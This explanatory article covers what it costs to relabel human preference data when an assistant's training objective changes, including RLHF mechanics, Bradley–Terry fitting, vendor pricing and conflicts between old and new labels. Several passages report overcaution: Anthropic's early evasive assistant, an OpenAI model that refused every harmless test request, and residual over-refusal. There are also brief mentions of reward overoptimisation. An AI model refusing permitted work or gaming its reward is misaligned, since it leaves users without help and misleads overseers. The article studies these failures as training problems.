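# The cost of relabelling human preference data when an assistant's training objective changes

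## How preference labels carry an assistant's training objective

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that can continue a text but don't reliably do what a user asks. Developers turn them into assistants with further training, much of which relies on preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. The people who make the labels work from written instructions that state the objective, which is how the developer wants the assistant to behave.

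A developer may notice that its assistant refuses harmless questions or pads its answers, and rewrite the labelling instructions to correct this. But the existing labels record choices people made under the old instructions. Some of those labels are now wrong, and replacing them takes money and weeks.

In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave four motives for a new training method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, to stop their assistant giving evasive answers, and to make the principles behind its behaviour easier to see. They also wanted to shorten development by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective". The paper gives each of the first three motives a heading and a discussion but gives the fourth neither, and its main text does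 not measure the time saved. The idea was still plausible because of the way human preference labels come to shape a model's behaviour.

### From instructions to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to general requests to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

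Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labelling instructions as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the developer and a data vendor agree on before labelling starts. The developer also needs labels because nobody can write a formula that scores an answer for tact, clarity or good sense. People can tell a better answer from a worse one, often when they couldn't have written the better one themselves. Mathematics and programming are partly an exception, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys a family of methods that train on such checks. Preference labels matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

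Next the developer gathers prompts, samples several answers to each from its own model, and asks labellers to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. With this method, a labeller typically ranks four to nine answers at once, and the developer breaks the ranking into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Anthropic's early interface instead showed two answers with an eight-point scale for how much better one was than the other. Lambert notes that training still used only which answer the labeller preferred.

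The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it returns a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. Last comes reinforcement learning. The trained model, which is the assistant under training, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm adjusts the trained model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it maximises

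$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers, π, has moved from that of the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training could lead the model to produce strange text that happens to score well.

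Ouyang and colleagues ran this last step, reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in the contractors' place. Contractors had earlier written about 13,000 sample answers for the model to imitate, so preference labels weren't the only way the objective reached InstructGPT. But during reinforcement learning, a sentence in the labelling instructions could affect the assistant only if it had changed what labellers chose and the reward model had learned that change.

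Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular simpler method, trains the model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. This makes training considerably simpler, but the developer still depends on the labels just as much.

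### One pair in the Bradley–Terry formula

The rule that connects labels to scores comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A explains when they are and aren't. Answer B only tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The instructions favour usable information, so the labeller picks A. If the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability because, as Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

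Training fits the scores to the labels by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. With A as the recorded choice, this penalty is about 0.20, and training makes only a small correction to the reward model. Had the labeller picked B, the penalty would be about 1.70, and training would make a large correction to raise B's score relative to A's. If many labellers saw this pair and four in five chose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The size of a score gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, across this pair and others like it.

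The label is a single bit that records that A won, but not whether it won because it was direct, because it was longer, or because it mentioned the risks. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. The explanations can be separated only by collecting many other pairs, in which the more direct response isn't always the longer one.

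### An objective that nobody can edit like a sentence

After labelling, the objective exists in the training data only as a pattern across many thousands of choices. A developer can change the sentence on medical questions in the instructions, but no single row of the data corresponds to it. Labellers didn't record which choices that sentence decided, and those choices also reflect tone, length, accuracy and any other differences between the two answers. The reward model's weights are no easier to edit, because they combine all of these influences into one score.

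Bai and colleagues wrote that RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, and that even when a developer publishes them, nobody can feasibly understand or summarise their combined effect. Their own training set for helpfulness alone held 135,296 human comparisons.

Preference data holds the labellers' reading of the instructions, because words such as "helpful" and "harmless" can be read in several ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that labellers may share the same values but disagree about what those words mean. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and their own researchers. Outsiders can rarely check how closely the labellers' reading matches the developer's intention. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the path from written specification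 to data to behaviour largely unaudited.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) say that practitioners lack a clear understanding of what their feedback data encodes. Their method searches the data for human-readable features without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. It also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labellers actually expressed. They applied the method to seven datasets and found a small number of human-readable features. This helps a developer understand the data it has bought, but doesn't by itself change that data.

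Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct what a preference model infers from their choices. A language model writes out reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions. The method then ties each dimension to a direction in the numerical space the preference model uses. After each choice, a participant sees in plain words what the model would infer ("likes" or "would prefer to skip" a certain quality) and can correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, these corrections improved the model's predictions of choices it had not seen.

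This qualifies the claim that learned preferences can't be edited in words, but only narrowly so far. The participants were correcting a model of their own tastes, which is much smaller in scope than a developer's policy for all users. The dimensions the researchers extracted for chatbot answers also captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines, so participants could not have edited most of what distinguishes one chatbot answer from another. A developer who wants a different objective for an assistant still has to change the labels or find another source of reward.

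### Relabelling, recollection and AI feedback

A revision is one change to the objective plus the work of training a model to meet it. A developer who keeps using preference labels can do that work in two ways. Relabelling means having someone judge the stored prompts and answers again under the new instructions. Recollection means gathering new pairs of answers and having someone judge those.

Relabelling is not enough when neither stored answer meets the revised objective. Suppose that both stored answers to the painkiller question send the user to a pharmacist, one politely and one curtly, and that the revised objective is to give direct information. A new judgement of this pair can still be useful, since the preferred answer only has to be better than the other and a model can learn from two bad answers. But neither answer is an example of a good direct answer, so the developer needs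 new answers to show the reward model what one looks like.

Either people or a model can do either job. AI feedback means preference labels or scores that a model produces in place of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Reward model training and reinforcement learning then proceed as before. Bai and colleagues replaced only the harmlessness labels this way and kept human labels for helpfulness.

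Combining human and model labels has remained common. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, human annotators labelled a "gold" portion of the data under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences labelled more. The developers tested the resulting reward model against the gold labels and used its mistakes to decide which examples to annotate next. The largest companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and models, and Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest systems is unknown.

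### Four reasons for buying fresh labels

A revised training objective is one of four reasons a developer might order new preference labels. It differs from the others because the developer's own decision makes the old labels wrong. A labeller who followed the old instructions perfectly may have chosen responses that are worse under the new objective.

Correct labels can also lose their usefulness as the trained model drifts away from the answers that people judged. The reward model then has to score answers unlike any it has learned from, so developers want on-policy data, which means labels on answers from the current trained model or a close relative of it. Wang and colleagues describe an early test at Anthropic. The researchers split their preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained assistants against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar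 scores at first, but at high scores the one used in training rated the assistant higher than the other did. The test shows that a reward model becomes less trustworthy as an assistant is trained against it, though it doesn't show that fresh labels fix the problem. Anthropic's next step provides better evidence that they help. It retrained its reward models and assistants roughly every week on new human feedback, and crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants substantially higher.

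New kinds of user request create a different gap in the labels. Lambert notes that the choice of prompts determines the range of topics a model trains on. In the InstructGPT comparison data, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 3.5% were classification tasks. Most of the prompts OpenAI received were in English. If customers later start asking for legal drafting in Portuguese, the developer will have almost no relevant labels, even if the objective has not changed. OpenAI faced this problem at the start. Customers rarely sent instruction-like requests to the original GPT-3, so the company asked its labellers to write some.

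Finally, labellers' standards can shift even when the instructions stay the same. Lambert's lecture lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways real preferences break the theory's assumptions. People tire, gain experience, or settle into habits the instructions don't cover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this annotator drift from drift in the trained model. It prescribes calibration tasks and periodic audits to keep labellers consistent, and further rounds of data collection and adversarial prompts for a model that has begun to produce unusual answers.

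Training an assistant towards a revised objective changes what it writes, so its answers often drift away from the stored ones. A developer who has carefully relabelled every old pair may still need new pairs a few weeks later. Bai and colleagues expected AI feedback to help here too, because a model could keep labelling the assistant's latest answers and so keep the reward model up to date with them. The cost of labels after a revision therefore usually covers both the new objective and the drift, and a developer who never changed the objective would still have paid for some of the drift.

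## What one round of human labelling costs in money and time

A developer that needs new preference labels can hire labellers itself or use a data vendor, a company such as Scale AI that recruits and manages them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, gives one of the few public accounts of such a purchase. He writes that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and he expects the process to become cheaper and more automated as AI feedback takes over more of it.

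### Before the first label arrives

The developer first has to find a vendor with labour to spare. Lambert compares this to buying NVIDIA's newest chips, because supply is short and connections help. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new company may wait longer for its data. Vendors often discount the first batches to win later business. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

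Next the two sides agree on the labelling instructions. If the wording is vague, labellers fall back on their own habits. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI experiment in which some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. When the policy changes, someone has to revise the instructions, with new examples and corner cases that all the labellers will interpret in the same way.

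The work also has to fit the vendor's schedule. Vendors plan their specialists' time weeks or months ahead, and Lambert says that a developer must book high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance. A developer who would rather collect the data a month later, perhaps because the objective is about to change again, can't always move the booking.

Labellers also need training. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators took a course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join the project (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Training can cost more than the labelling. It was the largest single expense in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project to caption videos in detail, and the main reason the researchers stopped at about 4,000 videos. Choosing between two answers is easier to learn than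 writing technical captions, so training probably takes a smaller share of the cost of preference labels. But part of the training cost recurs whenever a revision changes the instructions enough that labellers have to unlearn the old ones.

### Six weeks of deliveries

Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. In the first weeks, the developer reads the labels, tells the vendor what is wrong with them and narrows the instructions. It expects to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones, and hopes to see the new data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week.

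The team must be able to train on each batch of preference data as it arrives, so Lambert wants the training code, the evaluations and the plans for using the data in place before deliveries start. Without them, the developer can't tell the vendor what to change, and the data may become outdated before anyone uses it. A team doing this for the first time can reach the last weeks with no measurable gain, while still paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model, and he treats this as a normal business cost.

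Larger collections take many rounds. Meta gathered the preference data for Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, in 14 stages. Lambert cites this as an example of a developer improving its model while still collecting data.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is more recent and better documented. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers, of which 18,638 are on general topics, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science and mathematics. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged the pairs. Scale AI supplied the labellers for the English subsets, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual one. The work began in August 2024, and NVIDIA released the data in March 2025. Those seven months also include analysis and preparation for release, so collection took at most that long.

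A small team labels more slowly but is simpler to manage. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, 25,000 pairs would take eight to thirteen weeks. A vendor can finish sooner by adding people, but the developer then has more people to train and more disagreement to resolve.

### Audits and rejected labels

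While the labels come in, the developer has to keep checking them. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits in which OpenAI's researchers reviewed a sample of the labels, looked for gaps in the instructions, and sent out corrections. The labellers had to produce four answers to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The researchers had asked for a "diverse" set of answers, and during the collection they had to keep explaining what that meant and supplying examples, even though the labellers knew the policies and had spent several months on similar prompts.

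The same routine appears outside preference data. For *SAM 3* (2025), an image-segmentation model from Meta, the researchers met their vendor every week, answered its questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet, and frequently added new corner cases to the guidelines. Each update causes a smaller version of the problem caused by a change in training objective, because existing labels may not fit the new guidelines. Mu and colleagues note that fixing a fault in human data may require discarding labels or spending a long time collecting them again.

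Some faults appear only after training. When Mu and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on their human safety data, the trained model refused every harmless request in their test set. They traced this to the mix of examples. The instructions had not specified how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their poorly rated answers, and only a third did. Refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

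The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and then trained again. An auditor reading labels one at a time could easily have missed the fault, because each label could be correct while the dataset as a whole trained the wrong behaviour. The cost of the round includes a failed training run and the researchers' time, neither of which appears on the vendor's invoice.

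Developers also buy several judgements of the same pair and discard outliers. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a six-point scale and write a sentence or two of justification. It dropped a pair if anyone marked both answers as invalid. Otherwise it kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the published dataset, but NVIDIA did not train its reward models on them. The 40,476 published pairs therefore required about 121,000 to 202,000 judgements, plus those for the pairs NVIDIA dropped.

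The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. Scale AI's labellers tended to judge one answer clearly better, while Translated's gave more judgements close to a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to state clear preferences, though Translated's multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the answers closer in quality. A developer that changes vendor between revisions therefore risks a shift in its labels unrelated to the new objective.

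### The price of one comparison

Published prices differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they cover different work. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates $1 to $10 or more for one piece of human preference data, compared with less than a cent for a label from a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for judgements that took labellers ten seconds to five minutes.

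*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating a data collection similar to one from 2022 would cost $1.30 to $1.55 per example. The 2022 collection paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and produced roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The estimate covers only the labellers' pay. A developer buying through a vendor also pays for recruitment, management and the vendor's profit.

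The cheapest labels come from simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers sorted TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each. Reading two long answers and checking their facts takes far longer, and specialists charge more per hour.

Most public figures for specialist pay come from people who build tests for AI models. *ORCA* (2026), a test of translating data-science code, paid $24 an hour to people with five to ten years of professional experience. A simpler translation took about 20 minutes, plus 15 minutes for verification, or $14. A whole project took about two and a half hours in total, or $60. *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through expert-level text and images, paid a base rate of $7 an hour to annotators matched to questions by their university subject. Each question took ten minutes to annotate and four to validate, which cost about $1.60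 at that rate.

Neither project bought preference labels, but their hourly rates can be used to estimate what expert comparisons might cost. If a data scientist on $24 an hour needs five minutes to compare two pieces of code, the judgement costs $2. Three independent judgements cost $6, or $24 if the code is long enough that each takes 20 minutes. Expert comparisons can therefore easily reach the upper end of Lambert's range before a vendor adds its margin.

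### A formula for one round

The cost of a round, *C*, depends on four quantities:

$$C = S + \frac{N\,p}{k}$$

*S* is the set-up cost, which covers the contract, the instructions, labeller training and the developer's preparation. *N* is the number of usable labels the developer needs, *p* is the price of each label it buys, and *k* is the share of those purchased labels it keeps. If the developer wants several people to judge each pair, *p* has to cover all their judgements.

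As an illustration, suppose a developer needs 20,000 usable pairs, pays $10 for every pair it buys, and keeps 80% of them. It must buy 25,000 pairs for $250,000. Four revisions of this size in a year would cost $1 million before any set-up cost. If each round of labelling takes six weeks, the developer would also spend 24 weeks of the year waiting for labels.

The result depends heavily on the price and the share of pairs kept. The table gives the cost of the same 20,000 usable pairs, again excluding set-up.

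| Price per pair | 80% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70, the top of the range for *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $17,500 | $28,000 |
| $1.30, the lower estimate from Banerjee and colleagues | $32,500 | $52,000 |
| $10, as in the illustration | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| $14, the cost of a simpler *ORCA* task | $350,000 | $560,000 |

The share of labels a developer keeps depends partly on how long the order runs. If weekly batches are equal in size, and the developer discards half of each of the first two and 5% of each later one, it would keep 80% of a six-week order but only 65% of a three-week order. At $10 per labelled pair, 20,000 usable pairs from the three-week order would cost about $308,000. Frequent small revisions can therefore cost more per usable label than rare large ones, unless the developer keeps the same labellers and they need less calibration each time. A contract may also require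 the vendor to replace rejected labels for free, which protects the developer's budget, but the developer still has to wait for the replacements.

A developer who saves money by ordering fewer labels may get too few to change the model's performance much. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on human preference data at different budgets and used another model to judge the results. On general helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 examples from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data at their estimated price, and the models trained on them performed about as well as before. Human data became competitive with synthetic data only at $13,000, or 10,000 examples.

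Training on a small set of new labels can even make a model worse. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote summaries that the judge preferred to reference summaries 41% of the time before any training. After training on 230 human-labelled examples, this fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 examples to return to the starting level and 12,000 to reach 53%. The models had no earlier assistant training, so a developer correcting one narrow habit in a finished assistant may need fewer labels. But the experiment suggests that even a one-sentence change to the objective may need more than a handful of new labels.

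### Labelling beside the rest of the training bill

One could object that the cost of relabelling, though real, is too small to influence how anyone trains a model. Large developers spend enormous sums on computing, and $1 million a year for labels would be only 1% of a $100 million training budget.

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the combined estimated 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies with the reported computing costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the paper.

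This comparison is lopsided, though, because the revenues cover everything the labelling companies sold, including work unrelated to preference labels, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs. Zhu and Kang say they left out earlier research and the building of data centres. Their ratio shows that human data as a whole is a major expense, but not that preference labels cost a large developer more than computing. For total development cost, the objection probably holds.

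A developer that changes its objective doesn't normally retrain the underlying language model. It pays for new labels, a new reward model and another round of reinforcement learning, so the cost of labelling should be compared with the cost of these steps rather than with total development cost. Labels can be a large part of this smaller total. Zhu and Kang cite MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose training took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. They assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each example, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. That price is a guess and far too high for most preference labels. At $10 each, the examples would still cost $1.4 million, nearly three times as much as the computing. Even the illustrative round of $250,000 would cost half as much as MiniMax's computing.

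The gap between labelling and training costs is greatest for small developers. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that adapting an open model with 8 billion parameters to 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented processor that cost $1.75 an hour. The paper cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to annotate one example. At that rate, labelling the same data would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The researchers used a cheap training method that changes only a small part of the model, and reinforcement learning on a large assistant costs far more. But a small company that can easily afford to retrain a model may be unable to afford new human labels each time its training objective changes.

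A large company can afford a round of human labelling, and vendors serve it sooner because of its money and reputation. It still has to agree on new instructions, discard poor early batches and wait several weeks before it can tell whether the labels are improving the model.

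## Why a revised objective makes existing labels wrong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, in a particular culture and often under time pressure. A developer might avoid another six-week round of labelling by keeping all its old labels and adding a smaller batch made under the new instructions, but the combined data would then mix judgements made under different instructions. Unless the stored record includes the version of the instructions, nothing in the data used to train the reward model will show which labels are current.

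### 900 old labels against 300 new ones

Suppose an assistant can decline a request evasively, by saying only "I can't answer that", or it can explain what is wrong with the request and suggest something safer. Under the old instructions, labellers chose the evasive refusal in 900 comparisons. The developer now wants explanations, and labellers following the new instructions have chosen the explained refusal in 300 comparisons. For simplicity, we treat all 1,200 comparisons as judgements of the same pair.

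Let *d* be the explained refusal's score minus the evasive refusal's score. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the explained refusal a probability σ(*d*) of winning, so training minimises

$$L(d) = -300\,\ln \sigma(d) - 900\,\ln\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)$$

The minimum is where σ(*d*) equals 300/1,200, or 0.25, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{300}{900} \approx -1.10$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In the simplest case, the fitted reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes. The 300 new labels have weakened the old preference, but the evasive refusal still receives the higher reward.

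| New labels, beside 900 old ones | Fitted gap | Predicted chance that the explained refusal wins |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 600 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 900 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 2,700 | 1.10 | 75% |

The developer needs 900 new labels to make the reward model indifferent, which is 600 more than the 300 it already has. Relabelling requires fewer labels, because each reversal removes an old label from one side and adds it to the other. Reversing 300 old labels leaves 600 on each side. For a gap of 1.10 in favour of explanations, the developer must either reverse 600 old labels or collect another 2,400 new ones.

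It could also delete the 900 old labels, but it would lose whatever the reward model learned from them about tone or accuracy. Counting each of the 300 new labels three times would also produce a tie, but it would triple the effect of any mistakes in them.

When the gap is −1.10, explained refusals win a quarter of the labels, but reinforcement learning can make them almost disappear from the assistant's behaviour. Under the formula given earlier, with its penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the best-scoring trained model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by *e* to the power *d*/β. If β is 0.1, the odds of an explained refusal against an evasive one fall by a factor of about 59,000. Real training stops well short of this limit, but it still pushes the assistant towards whichever answer scores higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement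 Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a penalty of only 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant and suggests that even this might be unnecessary.

Real datasets contain more than two kinds of answer, which makes the result harder to predict. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. An unrecorded change of instructions is an example. The paper proves that standard Bradley–Terry training combines labels from different hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

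Suppose the pool also contains refusals that lecture the user at length. Labellers under the old instructions, who made 55% of the labels, ranked the evasive refusal first, the explained one second and the lecture last. Labellers under the new instructions ranked the explained refusal first, the lecture second and the evasive refusal last. If every pair comes up equally often, the explained refusal wins 72.5% of its comparisons, the evasive one 55% and the lecture 22.5%. The explained refusal ranks first, as the developer wants, but only because the dataset happened to include lectures. When labellers compared it directly with the evasive refusal, they chose the evasive one 55% of the time.

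Developers routinely mix old and new labels, often with good results, but doing so after the objective has been revised puts contradictory labels into one dataset. Anthropic added each new batch of comparisons to its existing data before retraining. In a controlled test that used about 44,000 comparisons for each assistant, crowdworkers preferred the one trained on a mixture of early and recent data to the one trained on early data alone. Both sets of labels concerned helpfulness, however, and Anthropic was adding better answers rather than changing what it wanted from them.

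*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives some experimental evidence that such contradictions do damage, though from agents playing simple games. Training one reward model on everyone's pooled feedback worked better for bowling. In two more complex games it did no better than a method that relabelled the data by a vote among evaluators, which the researchers attributed to conflicting labels on similar stretches of play. Those conflicts came from differences between people rather than a change in objective. A vote wouldn't help a developer whose old labels outnumber the new ones, because the majority would still reflect the old objective.

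### Anthropic's evasive assistant

A reasonable labelling instruction can become the wrong one within a year, as happened with Anthropic's first harmlessness labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that the workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers, producing about 44,000 comparisons. An assistant could score well on this data by recognising harmful requests and declining to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Many early versions were too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

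By December 2022 the company wanted an assistant that would engage with such requests and explain its objections. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who compared finished assistants to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The new instructions applied only to these tests. One of the assistants had been trained with a reward model based on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and those labels predated the new instructions.

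This assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive and that the crowdworkers, following their new instructions, were marking it down. Their suspicion is supported by a model they had trained to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far a person had succeeded in getting an assistant to say something harmful. By that measure the same assistant became steadily less harmful during training, so it was apparently improving on the old objective while getting worse on the new one.

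Anthropic had also changed the company that supplied its crowdworkers, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the new objective. Bai and colleagues add that asking people to pick the more harmful answer, rather than the more harmless one, may have caused some of the evasiveness. The mismatch also affects the paper's main comparison. Only the assistants trained with AI feedback were aimed at the new objective, so some of their advantage over the one trained on human labels may have come from newer instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

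Old labels can also work against a new objective indirectly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that raters consistently preferred an unhelpful answer to a harmful one. The rejected answers were more often long, formal or full of quotations. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to score long or formal answers lower in general. A refusal that gives reasons is longer than one that doesn't, so it could score lower even if the dataset contained no refusals with reasons.

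### Two faults in OpenAI's safety labels

No rule barred OpenAI's labellers from favouring answers with a US suicide hotline number. Once the developer adds a rule that the answer must suit the user's location, those labels become wrong for users elsewhere but may remain right for users in the US. Many prompts don't mention a country, so a reviewer can't always tell which labels to reverse. The new rule also has to cover users whose location is unknown, perhaps with a preference for general advice on finding local help.

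OpenAI's assistant refused every harmless test request because its reward model's training set had too few badly rated refusals, which shows how few labels it takes to teach a rule. Helpfulness data made up 99% of that training set and contained no requests for unsafe content, so it probably included few refusals. The reward model would then have learned almost everything about refusing from the remaining 1%, the safety data, where good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one.

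The effect of outdated labels therefore depends on their share of the labels that bear on the behaviour in question, so a developer can't ignore them just because they are a small part of the whole dataset. When Mu and colleagues trained on an outdated safety dataset, they also found a high rate of over-refusal, meaning refusals of requests the assistant should answer.

Adding refusals as bad examples fixed only part of the problem. Researchers checked the repaired model's answers by hand and found that it still refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with about 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness data. The repaired model gave no unsafe answers in this test, so its labels still favoured caution over usefulness.

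### A policy that old labels cannot express

OpenAI's move to "safe completions" in 2025 was a larger revision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company's earlier policy on wrongdoing was based mainly on the request. The assistant refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so.

This made the assistant sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the same information was requested in slightly more suspicious words.

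The new policy looks at the answer instead, and asks whether it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Someone who asks how car thieves operate can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, without usable detail. OpenAI trains the assistant to choose between a full answer, a restricted answer of this kind, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, models score each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

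$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose, for illustration, that full instructions for stealing a car score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If an old pair contains the instructions and the refusal, with the refusal labelled as better, that label is still correct under the new policy, and a reviewer would find nothing to correct. But the pair can't teach the assistant to give the overview, because neither answer contains it.

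Other old labels do reverse. When the policy was to judge requests, a labeller may have treated the innocent-sounding fireworks question as harmless and chosen the full answer over a refusal. The new policy prohibits that answer. The same dataset can therefore contain labels that are now wrong and others that are correct but no longer enough.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that the new objective produced a better assistant, which is a reason to revise the objective, but they don't report trying to reuse old comparisons. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training and asked outside reviewers to compare the answers. The reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model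 in 30%.

Automatic grading showed a larger improvement on malicious requests, more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. But the scale gave bare refusals the lowest mark, so the new model was bound to gain something by explaining its refusals. The reviewers' judgements are better evidence because they didn't depend on that scoring rule.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also aims to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Other developers who collected refuse-or-comply labels probably have the same gap in their data.

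### Finding the labels to change

Before a developer can relabel the affected pairs, it has to find them. Suppose it has 10,000 pairs, a new rule applies to 800 of them, and 400 of those labels should be reversed. If the pairs have tags that identify those 800, reviewers can read only those and reverse half the labels. Without such tags, they must read all 10,000 pairs to find the same 400 labels, or one in every 25.

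At $10 a pair, the price in the earlier illustration, the review would cost $8,000 with tags and $100,000 without, or $20 and $250 per corrected label. A quick first reading to sort the pairs would reduce the cost without tags, but someone would still have to open every pair.

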